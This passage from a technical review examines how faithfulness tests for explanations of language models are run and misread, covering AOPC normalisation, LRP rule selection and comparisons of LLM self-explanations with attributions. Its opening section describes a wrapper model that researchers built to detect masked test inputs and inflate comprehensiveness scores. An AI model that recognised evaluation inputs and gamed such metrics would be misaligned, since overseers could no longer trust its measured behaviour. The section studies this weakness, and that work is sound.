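The wrapper contains a second BERT model that Hsia and colleagues trained to distinguish three kinds of input: an intact text, the explanation's words alone, and a text with those words missing. For the two altered kinds, this model also predicts which label the explanation supported. The wrapper passes intact texts to the original model. For the other inputs, it returns a confidence in the supported label of 1 if the input is the explanation's words alone and 0 if those words are missing.

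For a review that starts at 0.90, a perfect detector would therefore produce a comprehensiveness of 0.90, whichever words the explanation lists. The table gives the average comprehensiveness on two *ERASER* datasets, using the top 10% of tokens as the explanation.

| Explanation | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, wrapped | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
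| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

The wrapper did not change the models' accuracy on intact texts. Sufficiency rose much less, by 0.05 on average for the film reviews and 0.20 for BoolQ, because the original model already made confident predictions from the explanation alone.

Random explanations also gained. Their comprehensiveness on the film reviews rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than that of every unwrapped method. Hsia and colleagues print identical random results for BoolQ, which may be a copying error, but the pattern also holds on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, where random explanations rose from 0.04 to 0.91.

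Comprehensiveness correctly measures the confidence the wrapped model loses when the listed words are missing. But a higher score does not show that the explanation is better if the model has changed too. This matters for anyone who trains a model to be more explainable and offers its comprehensiveness as proof. It matters much less for comparing two attributions on one model that nobody built to detect the test.

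Training an evaluator on masked texts doesn't remove the problem. EVAL-X is a separate model that learns to predict the true labels of randomly masked texts. It is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the label, such as a comma for "negative" and a full stop for "positive". Hsia and colleagues took the predicted label and picked the words in the text that were most typical of that label in the training data. Given 10 of these words, EVAL-X recovered the label for 83.7% of the film reviews, and given 100, it did so for 92.4%, compared with 92.5% for the original model. Both scores are within the 10% margin they set for detecting a code.

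Such an explanation would list "dull" for a negative review whether or not the model had relied on the word. It requires the model's answer and a table of word counts, but no information about how the model reached that answer.

### Choosing LRP rules by the test

Researchers who use LRP have to choose its rules, and some do so by running a perturbation test. Brandl and Eberle used the AH-rule for Mistral 7B because it gave better faithfulness than the half-rule. They then reported faithfulness curves for LRP on the same model, and they don't mention using separate texts to choose the rule.

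Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, made the same kind of choice for models that classify cells by their active genes. Two of the three models they compared are adapted language models that read a cell as a list of gene names. They masked genes and used the area between the perturbation curves first to choose LRP over other methods, then to choose the LRP rules for each model.

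| Model | Random | Attention rollout | Gradient-times-input | Integrated gradients | LRP with the AH-rule | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.013 | 0.017 | −0.600 | 1.160 | 1.198 | 1.283 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.005 | −0.002 | −0.121 | 0.068 | 1.085 | 0.945 |
| scGPT (blood) | −0.008 | 0.885 | 0.268 | −1.576 | 4.948 | 5.140 |

They kept AttnLRP for Pythia and scGPT, and the AH-rule for Gemma. They used a validation set to choose the classifiers, but they don't report using it to choose the LRP rules.

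Picking the better of two results on the same data inflates the reported score. If two rules are equally good and their measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the higher score will be 0.03 too high on average. With ten combinations of rules, the highest score will be 0.08 too high on average. In practice the inflation is smaller, because the rules run on the same inputs and their errors are correlated.

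The choice matters little for the main comparison in the table, because even the worse of the two LRP variants beats every other method on all three models. The only close case is Pythia, where the AH-rule leads integrated gradients by 0.04 and the selected rule leads by 0.12, with no margins of error given. The comparison between the two LRP variants is weaker evidence, because the winner changes from model to model and could partly reflect noise.

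The two studies differ more in how they use the chosen rules. Brandl and Eberle report the outcome of the perturbation test as a main result. Tuning the rule helps LRP, which weakens their finding that LRP beats gradient-times-input on Mistral. Tuning does not explain their other finding that LRP does worse than self-explanations at identifying the first few important tokens, because any inflation would have favoured LRP.

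Rezaei Jafari and colleagues base their main claims on other measures. For the classifiers, they checked whether high relevance fell on genes that biologists use to identify each cell type. For a model that predicts how cells respond when one gene is altered, they simulated cells from a known network of genes and compared the relevance with that network. They did all their exploratory work on one simulated cell type and looked at the other only after they had settled on the analysis.

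They also replaced AttnLRP with the AH-rule in the part of the prediction model that combines cells, and the relevance rankings stayed almost the same, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946. This check takes little effort and is more informative to readers than a statement that the best rule was used, because a conclusion that also holds under the rejected rule didn't come from the choice of rule.

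Choosing rules on some texts and reporting scores on others removes the inflation from noise. The choice is still circular, because it favors the rule that best predicts the effect of a particular kind of removal. Scoring the rule with a different replacement for the removed words partly checks for this. Researchers who choose among several LRP rules should tune the other methods too, for example by choosing between sums and norms for gradient-times-input.

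### Scores from different models

The AOPC also depends on how a model uses its input words, even when the attribution is perfect. Edin and colleagues show this with four small models that take four inputs and output 1.0 when all four are present. In one model, the inputs add 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the output. Removing them from largest to smallest produces cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. In another, the inputs add 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and removing them in the same way gives an average of 0.90. Both orders follow the exact contributions, so the difference of 0.15 comes entirely from the models. The second model scores higher because it relies mainly on a single input.

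The other two models group their inputs in pairs, worth 0.7 and 0.3. In one, a pair counts if either input is present. In the other, it counts only if both are. Edin and colleagues tried every order to find the limits, and they correct a score by its position between them:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

The last column applies this formula to an AOPC of 0.60.

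| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | 0.60 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Adds 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Either input of a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Both inputs of a pair are needed | 0.65 | 0.925 | not attainable |

A score of 0.60 is therefore mediocre for two of these models and perfect for the third. The worst possible order for the last model scores 0.65, better than the best possible order for the model above it.

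The highest attainable AOPC differs as much between trained networks. On Yelp reviews of up to 12 words, it averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that had compared AOPC scores across models without such a correction. They suspect that counting how many words must be removed before the label changes has the same fault, since a model that relies on few words will change its label sooner.

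Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. Twelve words can be ordered in about 479 million ways, but removing words in all these orders produces only 4,096 different texts, so a program that stores the outputs needs only 4,096 forward passes. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orders word by word and keeps the best few partial orders at each step. Keeping five was enough for four of their five datasets, but the fifth, a dataset of news topics, needed 1,000.

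With a beam width of five, a text of 100 words took about a minute on BERT, which has 110 million parameters. They expect the time to grow in proportion to model size, which would mean more than an hour per text for a model with 8 billion parameters. The limits don't depend on the attribution, so one search is enough for every method. If the search misses the true limits, a corrected score can exceed 1 or fall below 0, which is a sign that the beam was too narrow.

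The correction works poorly when the order hardly matters. For max(a, b) in the opening example, the two orders score 0.55 and 0.50, so the correction turns a gap of 0.05 into the difference between 1 and 0. For the product, both orders score 1.0, so the formula divides by zero. Reporting the range next to the corrected score lets readers see when this has happened.

### Testing the tests

Nobody knows the true explanation of a trained network's answer, so researchers have to judge faithfulness measures indirectly. One way is diagnosticity, the share of pairs in which a measure rates a real attribution as more faithful than random scores for the same text. Chan and colleagues proposed it in 2022 and, according to Zhao and Aletras, found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency did better on it than the other measures they tested.

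Diagnosticity is based on the assumption that a real attribution is more faithful than a random one. This is doubtful for gradient-times-input, which hardly beats random scores on some large models. If the random explanation were more faithful in 20% of the pairs, a perfect measure would score 0.80, while a measure that always rated the attribution higher would score 1. A measure could even score well without running the model. For example, it could give higher ratings to explanations with more adjectives, if attributions pick more adjectives than chance does. A good measure therefore needs high diagnosticity only to the extent that the attributions in the pairs are good, and high diagnosticity is never enough to show that a measure is good.

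Another line of work changes the text in a way that should change the explanation. Manna and Sett search for adversarial examples, which are texts very similar to the original that get a different label. They replace words with near-synonyms, alter characters, or change names and numbers, and they keep only examples for which the model gives its new label a probability of at least 70%. If $\tau$ is the rank correlation between the explanations of the two texts, the distance is

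$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

A distance of 0 means identical rankings and 1 means reversed ones. Manna and Sett argue that the model must have reasoned differently to reach a different label, so a faithful method should produce a large distance. They call this adversarial sensitivity and present it as a necessary but not sufficient condition. They also avoid attacks that use gradients, partly because these could bias comparisons between gradient-based and other attributions.

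Even a model that only adds word scores casts doubt on the condition. Suppose a positive sum means "negative", and the scores are 2.5 for "dull", 0.3 for "story", −0.3 for "shot" and −1.5 for "handsomely". The sum is 1.0, so the model calls the review negative with a probability of 0.73. Replacing "dull" with "slow", which scores 0.5, lowers the sum to −1.0, and the model calls the review positive with the same probability. If the researcher explains the "negative" output both times, the exact contributions have the same order in both texts, so their distance is 0. If the researcher explains the predicted label each time, as Manna and Sett's definition implies, the signs flip in the second text, which reverses the order and makes the distance 1. The result therefore depends on which output the researcher explains, while random rankings get about 0.5 either way.

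According to Zhao and Aletras, Ju and colleagues had already warned that it is risky to assume a faithful method gives similar explanations for similar inputs and different ones for adversarial inputs. Manna and Sett cite the same work against only the first part of that assumption, noting that if explanations of two similar texts differ, the model may really have processed the texts differently. The linear example suggests that the second part needs the same caution, because a model can change its answer without changing how it works.

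### The case for perturbation tests

Several of these criticisms matter less when the tests are used to compare attribution methods on one model, which is their most common use. Normalizing the AOPC barely changed such comparisons in experiments by Edin and colleagues, who report rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 between the order of the methods before and after the correction, depending on the dataset and measure. The correlations for the order of the models ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. They conclude that researchers can skip the correction when they only rank methods within one model, although they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

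Removing an input is also most informative when nothing else in the input can supply the same information. In the model of altered genes, a separate input states which gene was altered, and the model can't get that information from the unaltered cells it also receives. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed this input, the correlation between predicted and actual responses fell from 0.506 to 0.035. The relevance that LRP gave to the input had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the resulting changes in the output, ignoring signs. Neither redundancy nor a clever search can explain that agreement, because the test removed a single input and LRP's relevance was computed without the removal.

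Cases this clear are rare in real text, but a researcher can estimate how much redundancy limits a result by comparing it with random orders and a beam search. Suppose random orders average an AOPC of 0.30 on a set of reviews, LRP scores 0.55, and the search reaches 0.60. LRP then achieves five sixths of the search's gain over random, using a single backward pass. If the search had reached 0.90, LRP would have achieved less than half of the gain, and the researcher could check whether groups of repeated words explain the largest gaps between the two scores on individual reviews.

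## Comparing a model's self-explanations with attributions

A perturbation test works on any ranked list of words, including one the model wrote itself. Suppose a model labels a review negative and, when a user asks why, lists "dull" and "story". A researcher can remove those two words from the review, separately remove the two words that LRP ranks highest, and compare how much each removal lowers the output. This tests both the self-explanation and the attribution, and either may do better. The researcher could instead count how many words the two lists share, but that method treats the attribution as correct, so any mistake in the attribution counts against the self-explanation.

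### Why researchers compare against attributions

A model's self-explanation can change with the wording of the request. Randl and colleagues asked for the most important phrase and got a whole sentence about the film. A request for single words would have produced a different explanation from the same model for the same label. An attribution is computed from the activations that produced the answer, so once the researcher has chosen an output and a set of rules, it stays the same regardless of later questions.

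Attributions also rank every token, whereas a model that lists five words from a news article doesn't show how it would rank the rest. A researcher can therefore compare a self-explanation with the same number of top-ranked words from the attribution. The ranking also includes tokens that models would rarely name as reasons, such as the start-of-sequence token.

Attributions are also practical for long texts, because one backward pass scores every token, while leave-one-out (LOO) needs a separate forward pass for each.

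### Why the reference can mislead

Gradient-times-input and LRP only approximate each token's effect on the model's output. In tests on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, gradient-times-input barely beat random scores on film reviews. If the attributions used as a reference rank words almost at random, even a perfectly faithful self-explanation will agree with them only by chance.

This may explain a result from Randl and colleagues, who compared the self-explanations of Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B with gradient-times-input on two tasks. In the first, the models classified 200 food recall titles into six kinds of hazard. One or two words, such as "salmonella", usually determine the answer, and the self-explanations correlated with gradient-times-input on all three models. In the second, the models labelled 200 snippets of film reviews, where the evidence is more spread out, and the two did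 not correlate on any model.

Randl and colleagues conclude that self-explanations do not generally follow the model's internal workings. Where self-explanations and attributions agree, they argue, the agreement is indirect, because both pick out the obvious word, as a human annotator would. But gradient-times-input has done much better on questions whose answer is in one place than on film reviews. The lack of correlation could therefore come from a poor self-explanation, a poor attribution or both.

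LRP would have been a stronger reference. Randl and colleagues left it out because they knew of no implementation that adequately handled the residual connections in transformers. But LRP treats residual connections like any other linear step, and Ali and colleagues had published their LRP rules for transformers two years earlier.

Both attributions also require the model's weights, so nobody outside the developer can compute them for a closed model. Randl and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters because of their hardware. They couldn't use larger models through an API because they had to modify the models' code to compute the gradients.

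Even with a good attribution and full access, a disagreement doesn't show whether the self-explanation or the attribution is wrong. If LRP puts "handsomely" among the top five words and the model doesn't list it, the model may have left out a word it used, or LRP may have overrated the word. A researcher can get some idea of how much of the disagreement comes from the attribution by computing a second one. Suppose AttnLRP and CP-LRP share six of their top ten words on an average review. A self-explanation that shares five words with AttnLRP agrees with it almost as well as another LRP variant does, so it would be wrong to call the self-explanation unfaithful because half of the words differ.

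### Counting shared words

If two lists each contain $k$ of the $n$ words in a text, they share $k^2/n$ words on average by chance. For five-word lists, that is 1.25 words in a 20-word sentence and 0.125 in a 200-word review. Two shared words are therefore weak evidence of agreement for the sentence and much stronger evidence for the review. The formula understates chance agreement when both lists avoid words like "the". If only ten of the sentence's 20 words are candidates, random five-word lists share 2.5 words on average.

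Randl and colleagues used Pearson correlation instead. They gave every token in the self-explanation a score of 1 and every other token a score close to zero, then correlated these scores with the attribution. If $p$ is the share of tokens in the self-explanation, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\bar a_{\text{listed}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{\sigma_a}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where the numerator is the difference between the mean attribution scores of listed and unlisted tokens, and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of all the scores. Even a list of exactly the right words usually gets less than 1. If the attribution gives five words the scores 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the model lists the top two, $r$ is 0.87. If the scores are 10, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the same list gets 0.70. A low correlation can therefore mean that the attribution puts most of its score on one word, and the count of shared words would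 not have this problem.

The way a study scales its scores can distort the comparison more. Randl and colleagues divided each set of scores by its sum. This is harmless when all the scores are positive, but gradient-times-input scores can be negative, and so can their sum. Dividing 3, −1, −1 and −2 by their sum of −1 gives −3, 1, 1 and 2, which ranks the most important word last and reverses the sign of the correlation. Randl and colleagues don't state whether they kept the signs. If they did, reversals in some texts would pull the typical correlation towards zero.

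Human rationales are a useful control because the people who underline evidence in a review have never seen the model's activations. Any overlap between their rationales and the attribution therefore comes from the text and the task. If the model's self-explanation overlaps with the attribution no more than the human rationales do, the overlap is not evidence that the self-explanation contains information about the model that a reader couldn't guess. Randl and colleagues found that, on both tasks, the correlations between self-explanations and attributions closely resembled those between human annotations and attributions. Where no human rationales exist, self-explanations from another language model would make a similar control.

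### Putting both lists through one test

A perturbation test must compare the same number of words from the self-explanation and the attribution. In the earlier four-token example, a self-explanation that lists "dull", "film" and "was" would lower the probability of "negative" by 0.58, while an attribution cut off after "dull" would lower it by only 0.50, even if it had ranked all three words in the best order. If the researcher allows the model up to ten words and the model lists six, the researcher should also take six words from the attribution for that text.

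Researchers also have to find the listed words in the input. A model may name a word that occurs several times, change its ending or invent it. Randl and colleagues marked the first occurrence of each phrase. If a review contains "only" twice, the first could be the wrong one, but marking both would remove more text than the attribution removes for one word. Researchers should apply the same rule to the attribution. If they remove both occurrences of "only" for the self-explanation, they can add up the attribution scores of both and treat them as one item. Invented words can't be removed, so the study should report how often the model produces them instead of dropping them without comment.

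A related problem arises when the prompt asks the model for a phrase. "Alas, these are only hints" contains several words that matter little by themselves, while an attribution method limited to the same number of tokens can pick the highest-scoring words anywhere in the review. A fair comparison would use the phrase of the same length with the highest total attribution.

Removing tokens in large steps makes the comparison even less precise. Randl and colleagues removed 20% of the tokens at a time and broke ties at random. Their film snippets average 344 characters, or roughly 85 tokens, so each step removed about 17. If a self-explanation covers eight tokens, the first step removes all eight along with nine that the model never mentioned. When a self-explanation fits within one step like this, the remaining tokens are removed in random order, so the rest of the curve shows little about the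 explanation. It's better to stop the test once the number of tokens removed equals the number in the self-explanation.

Removals should be limited to the review, since the model can't list the instruction or the chat template. The altered review should go into a new conversation, because the old one still contains the model's earlier answer, "negative", which the model can repeat however the review has changed. If a prompt asks for the explanation before the label, the explanation becomes part of the input to the label. An attribution may then give much of its score to the words of the explanation, and a ranking of the review's words alone omits the explanation's influence on the label.

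### LRP against self-explanations on four open-weight models

Brandl and Eberle have made the most direct comparison so far, and their conclusion changed between versions. *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) concluded that self-explanations agreed with human annotations more closely than LRP did and were about as faithful. The current version finds a sharper difference, in which self-explanations do better at the start of the perturbation curve and attributions favour tokens that carry no content.

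Four open-weight models labelled film-review sentences from SST and texts from RaFoLa, a set of news articles that people annotated for signs of forced labour. After giving a label, the models listed single words to explain it. This format allows their lists to be compared with the human rationales for the same texts, but does not specify the order of the words.

For the faithfulness test, Brandl and Eberle kept only the texts that a model had labelled correctly. This restriction makes sense for human rationales, because annotators mark evidence for the right label, which can't explain a wrong one. A comparison between self-explanations and attributions doesn't need it, since both explain whatever label the model gave. The restriction also excludes the cases where a misleading self-explanation would do the most harm, such as when a model calls a favourable review negative because of an actor's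 name but might list "slow" as its reason.

They then masked tokens step by step and recorded the effect on the model. They don't say what replaced a masked token, so readers can't judge how unusual the altered texts were for each model.

LRP gave better curves than gradient-times-input, as in the earlier tests, but the comparison on Mistral favoured LRP because its rule for that model was chosen by the same kind of test. Self-explanations gave the steepest drop over the first few tokens when Brandl and Eberle put the listed words in greedy order, and a weaker drop when they put the same words in random order.

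### What greedy ordering adds

To build a greedy order, a researcher tries removing the listed words and puts first the words whose removal lowers the model's output most. The test then removes the words in that order and measures the drop in the output. Unlike LRP's order, the greedy order is therefore based on the quantity that the test measures. This objection is an inference from the procedure, not a published result, but it can be checked on the four-token example.

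Suppose the model lists "dull" and "film" without an order, and an attribution ranks "film" first and "dull" second. The remaining words follow in the same order in every case.

| Order of removal | Drop after one word | Drop after two words | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation, greedy order | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.5575 |
| Self-explanation, average of both orders | 0.275 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Attribution, its own order | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.445 |

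In greedy order, the self-explanation outperforms the attribution by 0.11, although both contain the same two words. About half of that lead disappears if the researcher averages over both orders. The model gets credit for putting "dull" first, but the researcher chose that order using the model's output.

Greedy ordering also improves the results for randomly chosen words. If a program picks two of the four words at random and removes them in random order, the first removal lowers the probability by 0.145 on average. Putting the two words in greedy order increases that average drop to 0.27, because half of all pairs contain "dull" and greedy ordering removes it first in each of them.

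The advantage grows with the length of the list, since there are more removals to choose from. Suppose eight listed words matter equally, but removing each one disturbs the text a little differently, so the measured drops have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the drops are normally distributed, the largest of the eight will be about 0.07 above their average. If the list included every word in the review, the greedy order would become the kind of search that produces a ceiling for all attributions.

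Greedy ordering can only rearrange words that the model listed, so a steep drop shows that the list contained at least some words with a large effect on the output. It doesn't show that the model could identify which of them had the largest effect. Brandl and Eberle's result is therefore weak evidence that self-explanations rank the most important words better than LRP does.

Researchers can make the comparison fair in several ways. They can put the top words of each attribution in greedy order too, or average over random orders of both lists. They can also ask the model to rank its own words, which would test whether it can rank them correctly. The simplest solution is to compare the outputs after each list has been removed in full, when the order of its words no longer matters. In the example, both score 0.55 at that point. In every case, a random list of the same length should go through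 the same procedure to show how much the ordering contributes by itself.

### Formatting tokens at the top of the ranking

Brandl and Eberle report that formatting tokens made up 32% of the top tokens from the post-hoc attributions for Mistral on the part of RaFoLa listed as article 1, compared with 2.4% of the human rationales and 1.7% of the self-explanations.

The two lists can overlap less when the attribution includes formatting tokens and the model's own list doesn't. If eight of an attribution's top 25 tokens are formatting and the model lists only content words, the lists can share at most 17. A low overlap is then weak evidence that the two methods rank the article's words differently. Removing formatting tokens before taking the top 25 gives a fairer comparison of the words, and the share of formatting tokens is worth reporting separately.

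The high attribution scores for these tokens may be correct, because models use markers in their internal processing. Randl and colleagues make a similar point about punctuation, which gradient and attention methods often score highly. Punctuation may be crucial for processing the language without being important to the task, so they don't take the better results of self-explanations in removal tests as proof of greater faithfulness.

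Some of the 32% may result from how relevance was computed, however. Explaining a single logit instead of a logit difference can raise the scores of markers, and so can the choice of LRP rule. Brandl and Eberle used the AH-rule for Mistral, and in the example of the 1922 expedition that rule gave the opening marker a lot of relevance while AttnLRP did not. Recomputing the share with a logit difference and with AttnLRP would show how much it depends on these choices. Until someone does this, the figure describes one model under one set of choices and does not establish that formatting makes up a third of what drives Mistral's labels.

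### When the two protocols disagree

Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's self-explanations with LIME and occlusion (another name for LOO). The self-explanations did about as well as the other two methods in removal tests on film-review sentences, but differed greatly from both on measures of agreement.

Redundant words can produce this combination. If either "dull" or "boring" is enough for the label, a model that lists "dull" and an attribution that picks "boring" will score the same in a removal test and have no word in common. Low overlap therefore doesn't mean one list is worse. But the way Huang and colleagues collected their data gives other reasons for caution.

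Huang and colleagues couldn't read ChatGPT's logits, so they asked it to state its confidence as a number. In their examples, it answered with round figures such as 0.8 and 1. If deleting a word leaves the stated confidence at 1, the deletion counts as having no effect, even if the underlying probability changed. Occlusion therefore gives many words a score of zero, and the ranking among those words is arbitrary. The researchers took this to suggest that the usual way of evaluating explanations may not suit such models, and noted that people couldn't state the effect of a single word in a long sentence either. Open-weight models mostly avoid this problem because researchers can read their probabilities directly.

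Their request for word scores also mixed importance with sentiment, because it asked for importance on a scale from −1 (negative sentiment) to 1 (positive sentiment). "Dull" could get −1 for being a negative word, whether or not it had influenced the label. A model that can identify negative words could produce such a list without any information about its own decision.

Because people don't naturally explain themselves with decimals, Huang and colleagues also asked the model for a short list of the most important words. The paper gives the list's length as min(1, ⌊L/5⌋) for a sentence of L words, which never allows more than one word. They probably meant the maximum, which would give three words for an 18-word sentence. They tried both prompts with the explanation before the label and after it.

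Some of their prompts told ChatGPT to do its best even if a sentence made no sense, because it had sometimes refused to label sentences with missing words. This instruction lets the test continue, but it may also lead the model to output a guess where it would otherwise have responded that the evidence was missing.

### Human rationales as competitors

Human rationales are also a useful control in removal tests. In Randl and colleagues' tests on food recalls, human annotations and the self-explanations that listed words were among the most faithful explanations. On film reviews, human annotations and self-generated counterfactuals did best for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, while the other methods performed about equally.

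Randl and colleagues infer that self-explanations do well because they imitate human judgement. Their inference is reasonable, and it limits what anyone can conclude from a good removal score. A sensible reader can list words that strongly affect the model by guessing which ones should matter, and the model may have written its list the same way. A self-explanation would be better evidence of self-knowledge if it beat human rationales of the same length, especially on texts where the model relied on something a reader wouldn't expect.

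The food recalls are a difficult case for this comparison. The models' macro F1, which averages the score over all six classes, was only 0.30 to 0.36, so they often gave the wrong hazard. A human annotation of the correct hazard isn't meant to explain a wrong answer. The outcome also depended on how the models handled empty texts. Gemma 2B labelled every fully masked title "biological", which was also its original label for 30% of the titles. Those titles therefore had the same label at the end of the test as at the start, whichever explanation was being tested. In 83% of cases, Llama 3 instead reported that the text was missing.

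In *Mind the Gap*, a later version of the study, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) extended the work to three tasks and to models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They again found that self-explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the model's decision process. They describe a list of important words as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data. The larger models make it less likely that the earlier result was specific to small ones, but where the evidence is a weak correlation with an attribution, it is still unclear whether the attribution is a reliable reference.

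### Testing self-explanations without an attribution

A self-consistency check compares a model's explanation with its own behaviour. If a model names certain words as the reason for its label, it shouldn't be able to give the same label without them. In 2024, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral this way. They asked the models for the most important words, for a version of the text with the important words masked, and for a changed version that would get a different label. According to Randl and colleagues, the tests showed that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

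This check needs no weights, so it works on closed models, and errors in an attribution don't affect it. But it has no natural standard of success. Suppose masking the words the model named changes the label of 40% of the reviews. If masking a random list of the same length changes only 10%, and masking LRP's top words changes 60%, the model named words that matter but missed others that matter more. An attribution is useful here even if nobody believes it is correct, because it only has to find words whose masking changes more labels.

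Counterfactual self-explanations make the test easier to run. The model rewrites the text to change its label, and the researcher gives it the new text to check whether the label changes. For the review that ended "Alas, these are only hints", Llama 3 replaced the last sentence with "And indeed, these are more than just hints". In the 2024 study by Randl and colleagues, such rewrites changed the label of at least 94% of the film snippets for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, but of only 39% for Gemma 2B. On food recalls the rate was between 11% and 41%. The models had found the important word but didn't replace it with evidence for another class. Llama changed "salmonella" to "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard, and the Gemma models sometimes only put the word in bold.

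The 2025 version solves much of this problem by generating several rewrites with more randomness and keeping one that passes the check. On average, this was 16 times faster than SHAP, an attribution method that removes many combinations of words. A successful rewrite shows that the model labels the new text differently, but not that the changed words were behind the original label, since a rewrite that changes the entire review would also pass.

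In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested whether models can change the label while keeping the edit small. Edits that changed the label tended to be larger than necessary, and small edits tended to fail. This held across several models and datasets. Mayne and colleagues regard such explanations as ineffective at best and misleading at worst. Their conclusion is more pessimistic than that of *Mind the Gap*, but the two results are compatible. Checking the label filters out the edits that fail, and the size of the remaining edits determines how much they reveal about individual words.

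To compare a model's rewrite with an attribution, the researcher can treat the words the model changed as its list of important words and remove them from the original text. The test then isn't affected by any praise or criticism that the new words add.

### Attributions written out as sentences

Users are more likely to read a sentence than a table of scores. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) turns attributions into sentences and compares them with explanations that the models wrote themselves. It tests whether an explanation of a model's answer to one question helps to predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage. This test doesn't require removing any words.

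The experiment used 1,204 pairs of questions built from SQuAD 2.0 and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, predicted the tested model's answer to the second question in each pair, once without and once with an explanation of its answer to the first. The attributions came from MExGen, which removes or changes parts of the input and records the model's response. Templates then turned the top-ranked sentences or words into statements. One template began "The most important tokens for the model's prediction are" and then listed the tokens.

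The table shows how many percentage points the explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution, top words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution, sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Attribution, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
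| Self-explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The explanations that models wrote after answering helped a little more than the top words and much less than the top sentence. Whether attributions or self-explanations help more therefore depends on the unit of text. Comparing a sentence from the model with only a few words from the attribution would favour the model for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

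The large gain from step-by-step reasoning also needs careful interpretation. The model writes this reasoning before it answers, so the answer can depend on it, and questions about one passage often draw on the same facts. To check whether shared facts could explain the gain, Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict another's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions for the other two models by 18.2 points on average, compared with 20.3 points for those models' own reasoning. About nine tenths of the benefit was therefore available from a model that had no access to the process being explained. Human rationales create the same difficulty for removal tests, because good information about the passage can be mistaken for information about the model.

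When DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions for Llama, step-by-step reasoning again helped most, and the top sentence was the best form of attribution. The ranking was less stable when Hong and Roth trained small models to imitate the original ones, with or without their explanations. Reasoning still helped, but the gains from template-based attributions in one setting didn't reliably carry over to the other.

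These results provide little evidence about gradient-times-input or LRP. Hong and Roth left out gradient methods because they found no standard implementations for generated answers, and MExGen computes its scores from the model's response to altered inputs. One could test LRP in the same way by adding up its token scores for each sentence and putting the top-scoring sentence into the template. The competitor would be a sentence that the model itself picks. Comparing these results with those for another model's choice of sentence for the same question would then show how much of the gain came from the passage alone.
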